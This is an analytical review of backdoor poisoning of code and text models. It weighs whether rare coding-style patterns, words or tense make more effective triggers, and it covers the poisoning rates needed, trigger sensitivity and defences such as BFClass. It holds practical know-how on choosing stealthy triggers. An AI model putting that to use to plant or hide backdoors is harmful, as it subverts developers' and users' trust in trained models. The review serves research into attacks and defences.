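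A pattern's prevalence affects only its predictivity, not its availability, which is how easily the model can pick it out. A rare pattern can predict the target label almost perfectly and still be hard to pick out, which is one reason some rare patterns fail as triggers. The one-weight derivation can't show this because its model is linear and uses a feature exactly as much as the statistics justify. A deep network may use an easy feature more than that and a difficult one less. Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively unbiased, and proved under simplifying assumptions that the bias towards available features appears in networks with the common ReLU activation but not in linear networks.

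### Why rarity also prevents false triggers

Suppose the backdoor works perfectly: the model gives the target output for every input with the pattern and behaves like a clean model otherwise. The only new mistakes are then on clean inputs that contain the pattern and should have had a different output. Their share of all clean inputs is

$$p\,(1-q),$$

which is 0.8% for leading underscores and 12.2% for `my_name`, if *q* is again 45.8%. These are upper limits on the loss of accuracy, since a detector that is right only 63% of the time would have got some of those functions wrong anyway. A loss of 0.8 points disappears in the ordinary variation between training runs. A loss of 12 points would make a developer look for the cause.

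Clean samples that contain the pattern therefore hinder the attacker during training by weakening the link between the pattern and the target output. If the attacker overcomes this with more poisoned data, clean code that contains the pattern also causes a problem in ordinary use, because it sets off the backdoor.

Backdoor designers in other fields reason the same way. In *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict the properties of molecules, where the trigger is a small chemical group attached to a molecule. They note that an attacker may prefer rare groups because these are less likely to occur by accident, but they don't treat rarity as a guarantee of stealth. Their attack makes its final choice based on how closely the altered molecules resemble clean molecules of the target class. This is a way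 to raise *q* in the counting formula, since clean carriers that already have the target label don't harm the attack, however many there are.

### Where clean data are thin

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) studies a more general form of this question, which is what direction makes the best trigger if an attacker can shift inputs in any direction. It treats each input as a point in space. The attacker selects a fixed share of the training examples at random, moves each by the same vector, and gives them all the same label. The main assumption about the clean data is that each class is densest around its average and thins out in every direction.

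They call an attack successful if the poisoned model's error, on clean and on triggered inputs alike, is of the same order as a clean model's error on clean inputs. For a loss that measures absolute error, and a trigger long enough compared with the distance between the classes in that direction, their upper bound comes down to

$$\text{error on triggered inputs} \;\le\; \frac{1}{a}\,\big(E + C\,h\big).$$

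Here *E* is the model's ordinary error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, *C* is a constant, and *h* is the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the average of its class, measured along the trigger's direction. The bound for clean inputs is the same with 1/(1 − *a*) in front. For many learning methods *E* shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, but *h* doesn't, so with enough data the attack's success depends on *h*. *h* is small when the trigger moves inputs to where clean data are rare. The best direction for a trigger of a given length is therefore the one in which the density of clean data falls off fastest.

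If each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the most effective trigger shifts the data in the direction of least variance. The trigger's squared length must also grow with the logarithm of the number of training examples, because success is measured against a clean model that improves with more data. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, any shift in that direction works, however small. This last result has a counterpart for generative models, so the idea applies beyond classifiers.

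A simulation by Wang and colleagues agreed with the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. They drew 100 training points from two Gaussian clouds side by side and poisoned 20% of them. Error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the clouds. That was the direction of least variance in their set-up, but it was also the only direction that didn't move points towards or away from the other class, so we can't tell from the experiment which property mattered.

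*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about direction from different assumptions. The data again form two Gaussian clouds with the same shape, and the trigger is nearly perpendicular to the difference between them. The model is a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, and the number of input features grows in proportion to the number of examples, as it roughly does in modern datasets. The attacker adds the trigger to examples from only one class and flips their labels. For squared error, Flynn and colleagues prove that the model gives the trigger the most weight when it points in the direction where the data vary least. They confirmed this numerically for logistic regression and for ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained to distinguish two kinds of image.

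The other main result is less intuitive. The attacker can make the trigger stronger in the training data than it will be in use, and one would expect this to help. Up to a point it does, but beyond an optimal strength the attack gets worse. The one-weight model shows why. If the pattern has strength *s* in the poisoned examples, the error to minimise is (1 − *a*)*p w*² + *a*(1 − *sw*)², and the best weight is

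$$w = \frac{a\,s}{(1-a)\,p + a\,s^2}.$$

The weight grows with *s* when *s* is small. When *s* is large, the weight shrinks roughly as 1/*s*, because a very strong trigger needs only a small weight to give the poisoned examples their target label. With such a small weight, a weaker trigger has little effect when used after training. The exact solution for squared error in Flynn and colleagues has the same form, with *s* in the numerator and *s*² in the denominator. In both models, when clean data vary more along the trigger, the best strength is higher and the weight at that strength is lower.

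Clean accuracy, meanwhile, rises with the strength of the training trigger, because poisoned examples that are easy to separate interfere less with learning the real task. Flynn and colleagues saw both effects in ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning and a small patch of pixels in one corner as the trigger.

### From variance to prevalence

A coding pattern is either present or absent, so it has no bell curve. But if presence counts as 1 and absence as 0, a pattern with prevalence *p* has a variance of

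$$p\,(1-p).$$

The variance is 0.015 for leading underscores and 0.175 for `my_name`, about twelve times as much. For rare patterns the variance is almost equal to the prevalence *p*, which is why *p* appears in the one-weight formula where variance appears in the linear theory.

The match breaks down for very common patterns. The variance is highest at *p* = 50% and falls again after that, so a pattern found in 99% of functions has the same variance as one found in 1%. Adding the first to a function would be useless as a trigger. A better translation is how far a carrier lies from the average function, in standard deviations:

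$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

That comes to 8.2 for leading underscores, 1.9 for `my_name`, and 0.4 for giving variables their first value separately, which 88% of C examples do. This last pattern is so common that it has low variance, but a function that contains it is still close to average. Only a function without it would be unusual, and that function would be using the rare alternative style.

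### Room for a second rule

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) ask when a backdoor is possible at all. They define the memorisation capacity of a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, using groups of inputs that never occur in the real data. The capacity is the largest number of such groups for which, however the groups are labelled, some classifier in the family gives those labels and still labels all real data correctly.

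Manoj and Blum consider a setting with two classes, where some classifier in the family labels every input correctly and the learner always finds a classifier with no errors on its training set. The attacker can change an input only in ways that keep its true label. Under these conditions, they prove that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity, counted over the groups of inputs the attacker can create, is at least one, and that no attack can succeed if it is zero.

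For example, suppose a linear classifier takes inputs with *d* features, but the real data occupy only *s* independent directions. The classifier's weights in the other *d* − *s* directions don't affect its output on real inputs, so an attacker can use them freely, and the capacity is at least *d* − *s*. If the real data instead fill the space around the origin in every direction, and the family consists of linear classifiers through the origin, the capacity is zero because any change to the classifier would reduce its accuracy on real data.

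An unused coding style is like one of those spare directions. If nobody writes transposed loops, the clean data doesn't determine how the model should treat them. Strictly, however, the theorem requires the altered classifier to agree with the correct one on all real data, so it covers only patterns that never appear in clean examples that should have a different label. It therefore doesn't cover leading underscores, which have a prevalence of 1.48%.

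This explains why the counting formula seems to conflict with Manoj and Blum's finding that an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the clean dataset, so the poisoning rate can be vanishingly small. With *p* = 0, the formula agrees with their finding, because all carriers are poisoned and the share with the target label is 100% at any poisoning rate. With *p* above zero, the number of clean carriers grows with the dataset. If the dataset in the opening example had a million functions instead of 10,000, there would be about 14,800 clean carriers alongside the attacker's 100 poisoned ones. For a target output that no clean example has, the share would fall from 41% to 0.7%. A rare pattern therefore loses its advantage in a large enough dataset unless it is completely absent from the clean data. Wang and colleagues, whose bounds assume a fixed poisoning rate,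 leave open when an attack can succeed as the rate approaches zero.

### Is a trigger any different from a natural feature?

These arguments don't depend on an attacker, since a model would learn a rare pattern in the same way if it went with one label by accident. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is a basic fact about backdoors. The paper defines a feature as any yes-or-no function of an input, such as whether an image contains cat ears, so a trigger is a feature too. The training examples that contain a feature are its support, so a coding pattern's carriers are its support.

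Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with two image examples. In the first, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection in which hats occur but are rare. Each training picture was still plausible and correctly labelled, but a model trained on the altered data leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. In the second, they changed no training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary model answer "tennis ball". They conclude that, without some assumption about what natural data look like, no method can separate a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the data.

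The tennis ball is a special case of the counting formula in which there is no poisoning, so the share of carriers with the target label is *q*. If 60% of clean functions with `my_name` were non-defective, adding 1% of poisoned examples would raise that share only to 62%, and nearly all of the association would be natural.

One proposed assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more of them. In the one-weight model, if *k* poisoned and *m* clean examples contain the pattern, the weight is *k*/(*k* + *m*), so the first poisoned example raises it from 0 to 1/(*m* + 1). That is 0.7% for the rare pattern, which appears in 147 clean examples, and 0.04% for the common one, which appears in 2,236. A rare pattern is therefore a strong feature by this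 definition, at least for the first poisoned examples, though each further example has a smaller effect.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption on eight attacks using a small image dataset. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The assumption held for seven attacks. In the eighth, with 5% poisoning, half of the poisoned examples were enough to establish the backdoor, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. When they trained each model on 30% of the data instead, the trigger stood out again.

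Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features a model needs to do well on new data appear in only a few training examples, so a defender who made models ignore anything rare would also make them less accurate. One more picture of a rare dog breed, for example, can noticeably improve a model's accuracy on that breed. Such cases are common in code, where an unusual library call may appear in only a handful of functions and still be essential to identifying a bug.

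### What the arguments leave out

The geometric theories assume that an attacker can add the same vector to every input, at any strength and in almost any direction. With code, an attacker can choose only among rewrites that the language permits and that apply to the function at hand. Wang and colleagues allow the input to be a network's internal representation of the original input, which is a list of continuous numbers, but the same rewrite will move different functions by different amounts in that space, and the space changes as the network trains. Coding habits also come in clusters, such as the conventions of one project or textbook, so clean code probably doesn't thin out evenly around an average program.

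The finite optimum for trigger strength is especially hard to apply to code, where the closest equivalent of strength may be the number of times a pattern occurs in one function. It would take an experiment to find out whether a model trained on functions with ten rewritten increments would miss a function with only one.

Pretraining complicates the idea of rarity. CodeBERT, CodeT5 and StarCoder had all processed large amounts of code before Ye and colleagues trained them on poisoned data, so the weight on a pattern doesn't start from zero, and the relevant clean examples include pretraining code as well as the final dataset. Pretraining could help an attacker by giving the model a clear representation of an uncommon loop. It could also hinder the attacker if the model has learned to represent `i++` and `i = i + 1` almost identically because they mean the same thing.

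*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) tests trigger phrases on the language models Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. The phrases are frequent in the data for later training but rare in public text resembling the pretraining data, so that the model has no earlier association with them. Rarity was not enough. Short medical phrases were rare in the pretraining-like text, yet backdoors that used them often fired when they shouldn't have. Long, structured triggers worked cleanly even when some of their parts, such as the words "Answer Choices", were more common. The researchers don't know why. Prevalence alone would have predicted that the short phrases would work better, at least compared with those parts taken separately.

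Finally, the formulas treat a pattern as present or absent and ignore the code around it. The functions that Ye and colleagues poison contain the pattern but not the common form, whereas many clean carriers probably contain both. A network that uses this difference learns a combination rarer than the pattern itself, and the clean carriers that mix the two forms are no longer counterexamples. Context can also work against the attacker. If a model compares loops only with other loops, a transposed loop is several times more common than its prevalence among all C examples suggests.

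## Do experiments show that rarer patterns work better?

If the counting argument is right, a backdoor should get weaker as its trigger becomes more common in the clean data, at a fixed poisoning rate. Ye and colleagues tested this with CodeBERT on Devign, a defect-detection dataset. They used two naming patterns as triggers: words joined by underscores (`my_name`) and names that start with an underscore (`_myname`). The attack success rate fell as the patterns became more prevalent in the clean functions, and at a prevalence of 60% it averaged below 50%.

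On this task, a success rate below 50% may mean that no backdoor is left, because the clean models Lee and colleagues tested mislabelled at least half of the defective functions. A clean model would probably mislabel fewer in Ye and colleagues' experiment, because their weakest trigger on the same task succeeded only 6% of the time. Part of the backdoor may therefore have survived, but we can't tell without a clean model's error rate on the same test.

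This design has an advantage over most of the other evidence because it varies how common a pattern is while keeping the pattern the same. If it compared leading underscores with transposed loops, a difference in results could come from how easily a model recognises each pattern rather than from how rare each one is. But Ye and colleagues don't explain how they raised or lowered the prevalence. If they dropped functions instead of rewriting names in clean ones, they would also have changed the dataset's size and perhaps its mix of labels.

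Two patterns are enough to show that prevalence matters for some triggers, but not that it matters for loops or increments, since both patterns concern names and involve an underscore. One pattern's failure at 60% prevalence is also little help in choosing between a pattern at 1% and one at 8%, or in judging whether 10% is the right threshold for "rare". However, leading underscores were abundant in Devign and were still the most successful style trigger that Ye and colleagues tried on that dataset, with a success rate of about 97% when only 1% of the examples were poisoned.

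### How well do rare style triggers work?

The main experiments in the same study test whether triggers chosen largely for their rarity work at all, and how they compare with inserted triggers, but they don't vary prevalence. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT for defect detection, clone detection, translation and repair, and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data. They say they chose triggers from the patterns below their 10% prevalence threshold, giving priority to those the model learned fastest.

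They compared these style triggers with three inserted triggers: AFRAIDOOR's renamed variables, a fixed tag in variable and function names, and a fixed logging statement added as dead code. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Task | Poisoning rate | Style trigger | AFRAIDOOR | Name tag | Dead code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 1% | 93.72 | 99.66 | 99.65 | 100.00 |
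| Clone detection | 5% | 98.86 | 100.00 | 99.65 | 100.00 |
| Defect detection | 1% | 70.46 | 88.41 | 99.66 | 99.78 |
| Defect detection | 5% | 93.17 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.70 |
| Translation | 1% | 78.31 | 97.05 | 70.66 | 90.63 |
| Translation | 5% | 96.24 | 99.54 | 91.99 | 99.42 |
| Repair | 1% | 97.65 | 88.18 | 98.24 | 100.00 |
| Repair | 5% | 99.68 | 88.14 | 99.97 | 100.00 |

When 5% of the training data is poisoned, style triggers succeed on 93% to 99.7% of inputs. At 1%, they still do well on clone detection and repair, but on defect detection they reach only 70%, while the inserted triggers reach 88% to 99.8%. Performance on clean inputs stays within about 1.3 points of the unpoisoned model's on every task.

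Inserted triggers usually work better than style triggers. They did better in 31 of 36 comparisons, counting the runs with 10% poisoning. The five exceptions are translation at the two lower poisoning rates, where the style triggers beat the name tag, and repair at all three rates, where they beat AFRAIDOOR. The main argument for style triggers is therefore that they are harder to detect.

We would expect this ranking if rarer patterns work better, but it is weak evidence that they do. A particular logging statement hardly ever occurs in clean code, so it is rarer than any style pattern in the catalogue. But it is also the same string of tokens every time, which should make it easier to recognise however common it is.

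The averages for style triggers also depend on which patterns are included. The 70.46% for defect detection is the mean of five patterns whose rates range from 25.5% to 97.3%. For clone detection, Ye and colleagues tried 13 style patterns with 1% poisoning and listed nine as triggers for the main experiments. The four they left out had each succeeded about 2% of the time or less. So the 93.72% is what an attacker could expect after testing patterns on similar data. A rare pattern picked without testing could do far worse.

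Small differences in success rate between triggers probably mean little. Ye and colleagues report four different rates for the transposed loop on defect detection, all with CodeBERT and 1% poisoning: 58.6%, 74.8%, 77.4% and 86.3%. They don't explain the differences or report repeat runs, so this 28-point spread is the best available guide to how much results can vary between training runs.

The attack also works on other models. With 10% poisoning, style triggers succeeded 92.3% to 99.9% of the time on CodeT5 and 93.1% to 98.0% on StarCoder, across the same four tasks. Inserted triggers did better in 20 of the 24 comparisons. StarCoder was pretrained on a version of The Stack, the collection in which Ye and colleagues measured how common each pattern is. Its pretraining data therefore presumably contained many examples of every pattern in the catalogue, yet it still learned the backdoors.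 Earlier exposure might matter more with 1% poisoning, because 10% is a lot of poisoned data.

Finally, they trained CodeBERT to summarise functions in four languages, again with 10% poisoning. One trigger was a `for` loop with no condition in its header. The other was a composite of an ordinary `for` loop and an unusual counter name, such as `o` or `p`.

| Language | Loop without a condition | `for` loop with unusual counter | Best inserted trigger |
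|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 96.99% | 98.60% | 99.39% |
| Go | 97.79% | 97.19% | 100.00% |
| JavaScript | 89.97% | 89.57% | 87.57% |
| PHP | 92.18% | 91.98% | 100.00% |

JavaScript is the only language in which the style triggers beat all three inserted ones. As with repair, ordinary error adds almost nothing to these rates, whereas it inflates the figures for defect detection.

None of these experiments compares rare patterns with a matched set of common ones. They show that many rare patterns make effective triggers, especially at poisoning rates of 5% or more, but they don't show that the patterns work because they are rare.

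### Ninety-six versions of one trigger

Testing whether rarity itself helps requires many triggers that differ in frequency and as little else as possible. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, came close to this with an inserted trigger. Their models read a Java function and wrote a short description of it. The trigger was a line of dead code that would print a single word if it ran, and the target output was one fixed, irrelevant description.

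They changed only the word in the line. The 96 words were six-letter tokens such as "second" and "domain", each found in between 0.1% and 1% of the training functions. For each word, they poisoned 10 of 10,000 functions (0.1%). They did this for the pretrained models CodeT5, its successor CodeT5+, and PLBART, then calculated the correlation between a word's frequency and the attack success rate. The last two columns below were calculated from those correlations and the number of words, using the standard formulas.

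| Model | Correlation | Variation explained | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | −0.22 | 5% | −0.40 to −0.02 |
| CodeT5+ | −0.11 | 1% | −0.30 to 0.09 |
| PLBART | −0.40 | 16% | −0.56 to −0.22 |

All three correlations are negative, so rarer words tended to make better triggers. The one for CodeT5+ is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.28), so a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. For CodeT5, a straight-line relation with rarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in how well triggers worked (the square of the correlation), so rarity alone is a poor predictor. The other 95% must come from something else, such as the word's meaning, which ten functions the researchers poisoned, or chance in training.

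Rarity could still matter a great deal, because several features of the experiment would weaken any correlation. One is a ceiling effect. Every CodeT5+ run had a success rate above 88%, and two backdoors can differ a good deal in strength yet both succeed almost every time. Wang and colleagues chose a training setting to leave room for variation, but it left very little for CodeT5+.

The range of frequencies was also narrow. None of the words was as common as `++i` is in C, let alone `my_name`.

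The third reason is the trigger's design. The word was only part of a longer line, a print statement behind a condition that can never be true. Such lines almost never appear in ordinary code, so the line as a whole was rare whichever word it contained. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing words rarer than any other token in the line, but a combination of common tokens can be much rarer than any one of them. If the word had been the whole trigger, a word found in 0.1% of clean functions would have appeared in about 10 clean functions and the 10 poisoned ones, so half of the functions containing it would have had the target description. A word found in 1% would have appeared in about 100 clean functions, and the share would have fallen to 9%. That difference should have produced a much stronger correlation.

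They also tried six tokens that didn't appear in the training data, a mix of Greek letters and emoji. Testing each token on three models gave 18 runs, and 17 of them did better than the average for the 96 words. This supports the rarity argument, but the 18 runs aren't independent because they used only six tokens. An emoji in a Java print statement is also odd in ways unrelated to its frequency in the dataset.

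The results for false triggers are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Wang and colleagues conclude that rare and unseen tokens lower the false trigger rate. The unseen tokens did, with no false triggers in 16 of the 18 runs and one in each of the other two. Among the 96 ordinary words, however, rarer words had slightly more false triggers, the opposite of what they had predicted (the correlations between frequency and false triggers were −0.25, −0.14 and −0.16 for the three models). Only the correlation for CodeT5 is statistically significant, and the false trigger rates were tiny, averaging below 0.01% for the other two models. Perhaps rarer words produced stronger backdoors, which also responded to near matches.

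Other choices mattered more than the trigger word. When Wang and colleagues raised the batch size (the number of examples a model processes before each weight update) from 1 to 32, the average success rate fell from over 80% to under 5% at the same 0.1% poisoning rate. In most cases, the success rate also jumped from zero to above 80% when they increased the number of poisoned functions from three to nine. The counting formula doesn't predict such a jump. A small advantage from rarity might decide whether the backdoor works when the number of poisoned examples is near the jump, but almost any trigger succeeds when the number is well above it.

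### Earlier evidence from ordinary text

Researchers studying ordinary text had reported the same tendency several years earlier. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in models that judge how positive a review is. They tried trigger words ranging from very common ("movie" occurs 83,501 times in IMDB, a dataset of film reviews) to very rare. Rarer words did slightly better, but success rates were again near 100% in most settings, which left little room for improvement.

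The amount of poisoning helps to explain why. In most of their experiments, they added a poisoned copy of every training example, so half of the final dataset was poisoned. If the clean reviews were evenly split between two labels and 44% of them already contained the trigger, 85% of all reviews containing it would still have the target label after poisoning. With that much poisoned data, counting how often a trigger appears with the target label predicts only a modest advantage for rare triggers.

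Another trigger in the same study, verb tense, is the closest parallel to coding style. Chen and colleagues put a sentence's verbs into a chosen tense, which changes its form but largely keeps its content. With the future perfect continuous ("will have been losing"), the attack succeeded almost every time. With the much more common present perfect ("has lost"), success on IMDB fell by about 10%, and so did accuracy on clean reviews. On SST-5, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, success fell by only 0.5%. They attribute the difference to how common the present perfect is in each dataset, since it appears in 44% of the IMDB reviews and 5.3% of the SST-5 sentences.

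That explanation is plausible, but the experiments on the two datasets differ in other ways. The IMDB model was an LSTM, an older kind of network, and the SST-5 model was a large version of BERT, a pretrained language model. Changing one sentence alters a small part of a long IMDB review but all of an SST-5 example. The comparison between tenses within IMDB is more convincing because it uses the same model and reviews.

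Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, show how much the results depend on the model. They poisoned 5% of the training data to teach classifiers to label a film review negative if it praised a male actor in certain words. For the words of praise, they used four near-synonyms with very different frequencies in the IMDb data. The table compares BERT and its variant RoBERTa with an older method, which turns each review into a single list of numbers (Doc2Vec) and classifies it by logistic regression.

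| Trigger word | Occurrences | Doc2Vec with logistic regression | BERT and RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 1,681 | 33% | 100% |
| powerful | 980 | 42% | 100% |
| capable | 433 | 91% | 100% |
| vigorous | 18 | 100% | 100% |

For the older method, the attack succeeds steadily more often as the trigger word gets rarer. For BERT and RoBERTa, every word works perfectly, so this experiment can't show whether rarity affects modern models. The same experiment with less poisoned data might have shown a difference between the words.

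The differences between words in the older method's column should also be read with some caution. Nearly all the success rates in the paper are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that Yavuz and Gursoy tested each model on only 33 reviews. If so, the results for "strong" and "powerful" differ by three reviews. The rise from a third of the reviews to all of them is too large to be chance, but with four words we can't be sure that frequency is the only cause.

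### How much extra poisoning does a common trigger need?

A better way to avoid the ceiling is to fix the success rate and measure how much poisoning is needed to reach it. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) did this in *BFClass* as groundwork for a defence. They inserted words of different frequencies at random places in IMDb reviews, changed the labels to "positive", and found the lowest poisoning rate at which a BERT classifier gave the target label more than 90% of the time.

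The required rate rose almost in a straight line with the share of reviews that contained the word. The line they drew along the lower edge of their results is

$$\text{minimum poisoning rate} = 0.092\,\rho + 0.15,$$

where *ρ* is the share of reviews that contain the word. They don't state the units, and the formula makes sense only if both quantities are percentages. If they were fractions, even a word that never occurred naturally would need 15% of the data poisoned, yet they report that about 1% was enough for "director". Their own table of thresholds settles the matter. It gives a minimum of 65 poisoned reviews for the rare word "beginnings" in a training set of 42,500, which is 0.15%. For "the" it gives 3,679, or 8.7%, which the formula produces for a word found in about 92% of reviews.

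The next table compares this line with the one-weight model from the counting argument, in which a trigger works only if poisoned carriers outnumber clean ones.

| Share of reviews with the word | Minimum poisoning, BFClass line | Minimum poisoning, one-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15% | Any amount above zero |
| 1% | 0.24% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.61% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 4.75% | 33.3% |

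The counting argument is broadly right that a more common trigger needs more poisoned examples, roughly in proportion to its frequency. This is the most direct support for the rarity argument because it measures how many poisoned examples the attacker needs, not just whether the attack worked.

But counting greatly overestimates how much poisoning is needed. According to the line, BERT could learn a trigger found in a fifth of all reviews from 2% poisoning. At that rate, only about 55% of the reviews containing the word are labeled positive, compared with 51% of all reviews, so the word alone barely predicts the label. The line follows the lower edge of the results, so many words would need more poisoning than this, but still far less than counting suggests.

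The likely explanation is that BERT treats a misplaced "director", rather than the word by itself, as the trigger. A word inserted into a review at random is usually out of place, and a misplaced "director" is much rarer than "director". Li and colleagues' defence, which uses a pretrained network to spot words that don't belong in their context, offers some support for this. With "director" as one of five triggers, each in about 425 poisoned reviews, the network flagged it as the most suspicious word in 393 reviews with the same label. Coding style may give a model similar help, since poisoned functions contain the rare form without the common one. That would help to explain why a naming pattern can still work at a prevalence where it should fail based on counts alone. Even at 10% poisoning, the highest rate Ye and colleagues used, no trigger with a prevalence above 11% should work under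 the one-weight model.

Counting also doesn't explain why the line starts at 0.15%, or about 64 reviews. If no clean examples contain the trigger, a single poisoned example should be enough in principle. A penalty on large weights would produce such a minimum. The minimum might also arise because a network needs several examples to identify what they have in common. Wang and colleagues found a similar minimum in code, though it was only a handful of functions.

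By the BFClass line, 1% poisoning is enough for 90% success only if the trigger appears in at most 9% of clean examples. This is close to the 10% threshold for style patterns, probably by coincidence, since film reviews and C functions have little in common. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with two other networks and found that the line's slope got smaller as the number of parameters grew. If that trend continues beyond the small models of 2021, rarity will matter less in larger models.

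### Why an attacker might avoid the rarest triggers

Despite these results, Li and colleagues conclude that the best trigger words are of medium frequency, found in about 5% of reviews. Very common words require too much poisoned data. Very rare words require little, but are easy to defend against. Many text classifiers of the time replaced rare words with a placeholder, which would remove the trigger before the model processed it. Rare triggers also stand out in a plot of label purity, the share of reviews containing a word that have the most frequent label among those reviews. A word found in 0.1% of reviews, with just enough poisoning to work, would have a purity of about 81%. One found in 5% of reviews, with their 1% poisoning, would have a purity of 58%, which many words that aren't triggers also reach.

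The argument about placeholders doesn't apply to coding style, because a transposed loop consists of ordinary tokens that no vocabulary filter would drop. The argument about purity still matters if the defender thinks to count the pattern, but it is weaker than it seems, even for words. He and colleagues use a z-score that also reflects how many examples contain the word, and it is about 6 for the rare word and 8 for the medium-frequency one. By that measure the supposedly safer trigger is more conspicuous, although many words in film reviews have high scores for legitimate reasons.

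Li and colleagues also built a defence around the minimum number of poisoned reviews a word needs to work as a trigger. For each word, the defence counts the training reviews in which that word is the most suspicious, groups them by label, and compares the largest count with the minimum. It flagged "director", which needed at least 282 poisoned reviews and had a count of 393. It passed "the", which had a count of 713 but would have needed 3,679. On three datasets, the defence found every medium-frequency trigger and flagged no innocent words.

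## Why do some rare patterns fail as triggers?

Rare and common words are about equally easy to recognise, but style patterns differ in much more than frequency. Ye and colleagues tested 13 patterns on defect detection and 13 on clone detection, plus two inserted triggers, using CodeBERT with 1% of the training data poisoned. The table lists the patterns roughly from rarest to most common in C, with attack success rates in percent. Trigger sensitivity (TS) measures how quickly the model learns the poisoned examples.

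| Pattern | Defect: TS | Defect: success | Clone: TS | Clone: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i+=1` | 0.05 | 25.00 | 0.97 | 99.54 |
| Array memory allocated while the program runs | 0.11 | 84.62 | – | – |
| `_myname` | 0.32 | 97.34 | −1.92 | 2.05 |
| Transposed `for` loop | 0.16 | 77.36 | 0.94 | 99.77 |
| `i=i+1` | 0.04 | 29.39 | 0.98 | 99.46 |
| `num = num + 1` | 0.03 | 34.86 | 0.21 | 63.56 |
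| `MyName` | 0.04 | 38.10 | 0.97 | 99.88 |
| `do-while` loop | 0.10 | 67.44 | 0.99 | 99.77 |
| `++i` | 0.04 | 28.90 | −0.53 | 0.67 |
| `while` loop | 0.05 | 43.24 | 0.97 | 99.61 |
| `myName` | 0.03 | 27.08 | −1.83 | 2.05 |
| Arrays of fixed size | 0.11 | 25.53 | – | – |
| Several variables declared together | – | – | 0.82 | 84.33 |
| Variables declared at first use | 0.05 | 29.68 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| First value set separately | – | – | 0.96 | 100.00 |
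| *Inserted:* dead code | 0.68 | 99.85 | 0.99 | 100.00 |
| *Inserted:* name tag | 0.46 | 91.29 | −1.72 | 3.90 |

On defect detection, leading underscores (1.48% of C examples) succeed as triggers 97% of the time, but the even rarer `i+=1` (0.44%) succeeds only 25% of the time. Of the five patterns below 2% prevalence, three work well, and the two that fail are both increments. No pattern above 10% prevalence succeeds more than 43% of the time. At this poisoning rate, rarity looks nearly necessary for a style trigger to work, but far from sufficient. Across the 11 patterns with a clear prevalence figure, the rank correlation between prevalence and success is only −0.27, which could easily be chance.

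In clone detection, leading underscores work as a trigger only 2% of the time. Setting a variable's first value separately from its declaration works every time, even though 88% of C examples already do this.

### Trigger sensitivity

Ye and colleagues deal with this by measuring how quickly a model learns each candidate trigger. They poison some data with the trigger, train for a few epochs (passes through the training data) and record the model's average loss on the poisoned examples. Trigger sensitivity is the fraction by which that loss has fallen since the end of the first epoch:

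$$\text{TS}(t,k) = \frac{\bar L^{1}(t) - \bar L^{k}(t)}{\bar L^{1}(t)},$$

where $\bar L^{j}(t)$ is the average loss on examples poisoned with trigger *t* after epoch *j*, and *k* is a small number such as 2 or 3. If the loss is 0.80 after the first epoch and 0.20 after the third, the sensitivity is 0.75. A value near 1 means the model now fits the poisoned examples almost perfectly.

The value is negative if the loss rises. A rise from 0.5 to 1.4 gives −1.8, close to the table's values for three of the clone detection triggers. This can happen when a model learns the real task but not the trigger. As it gets better at recognising clones, it assigns a lower probability to the false label "not a clone" on the poisoned pairs.

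Sensitivity predicts attack success much better than prevalence does. Across the 15 triggers, its correlation with the attack success rate is 0.84 on clone detection and 0.79 on defect detection. For the 13 style patterns alone, the correlations are 0.80 and 0.81, so the two inserted triggers don't account for the relationship.

But sensitivity doesn't explain why some triggers work better than others, even though it predicts which ones will. Ye and colleagues trained the models in this experiment for three epochs, so if *k* is 3, sensitivity and success are both measured on the same finished model, sensitivity with the poisoned training examples and success with triggered test examples. Even if *k* is 2, sensitivity is measured most of the way through training, when it can predict the final result without showing what caused it.

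A pattern's sensitivity does not always match its success rate. Declaring variables at first use has a sensitivity of 0.72 on clone detection but a success rate of zero. Perhaps the model memorised the poisoned pairs one by one, which lowers the training loss without teaching it anything about new code. On defect detection, the two array patterns have the same sensitivity, 0.11, but one succeeds 85% of the time and the other 26%. Rarity predicts this difference better, because the more successful pattern appears in under 1% of C examples, while the other is the ordinary way to define an array.

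### Weak triggers or unreliable measurements?

Some of these failures may not be real. In a study of composite triggers, Ye and colleagues retested eight of the patterns on defect detection, with the same model and poisoning rate. The study also included a higher poisoning rate.

| Pattern | First experiment, 1% | Second experiment, 1% | Second experiment, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| `_myname` | 97.3 | 95.7 | 100.0 |
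| Transposed `for` loop | 77.4 | 58.6 | 81.1 |
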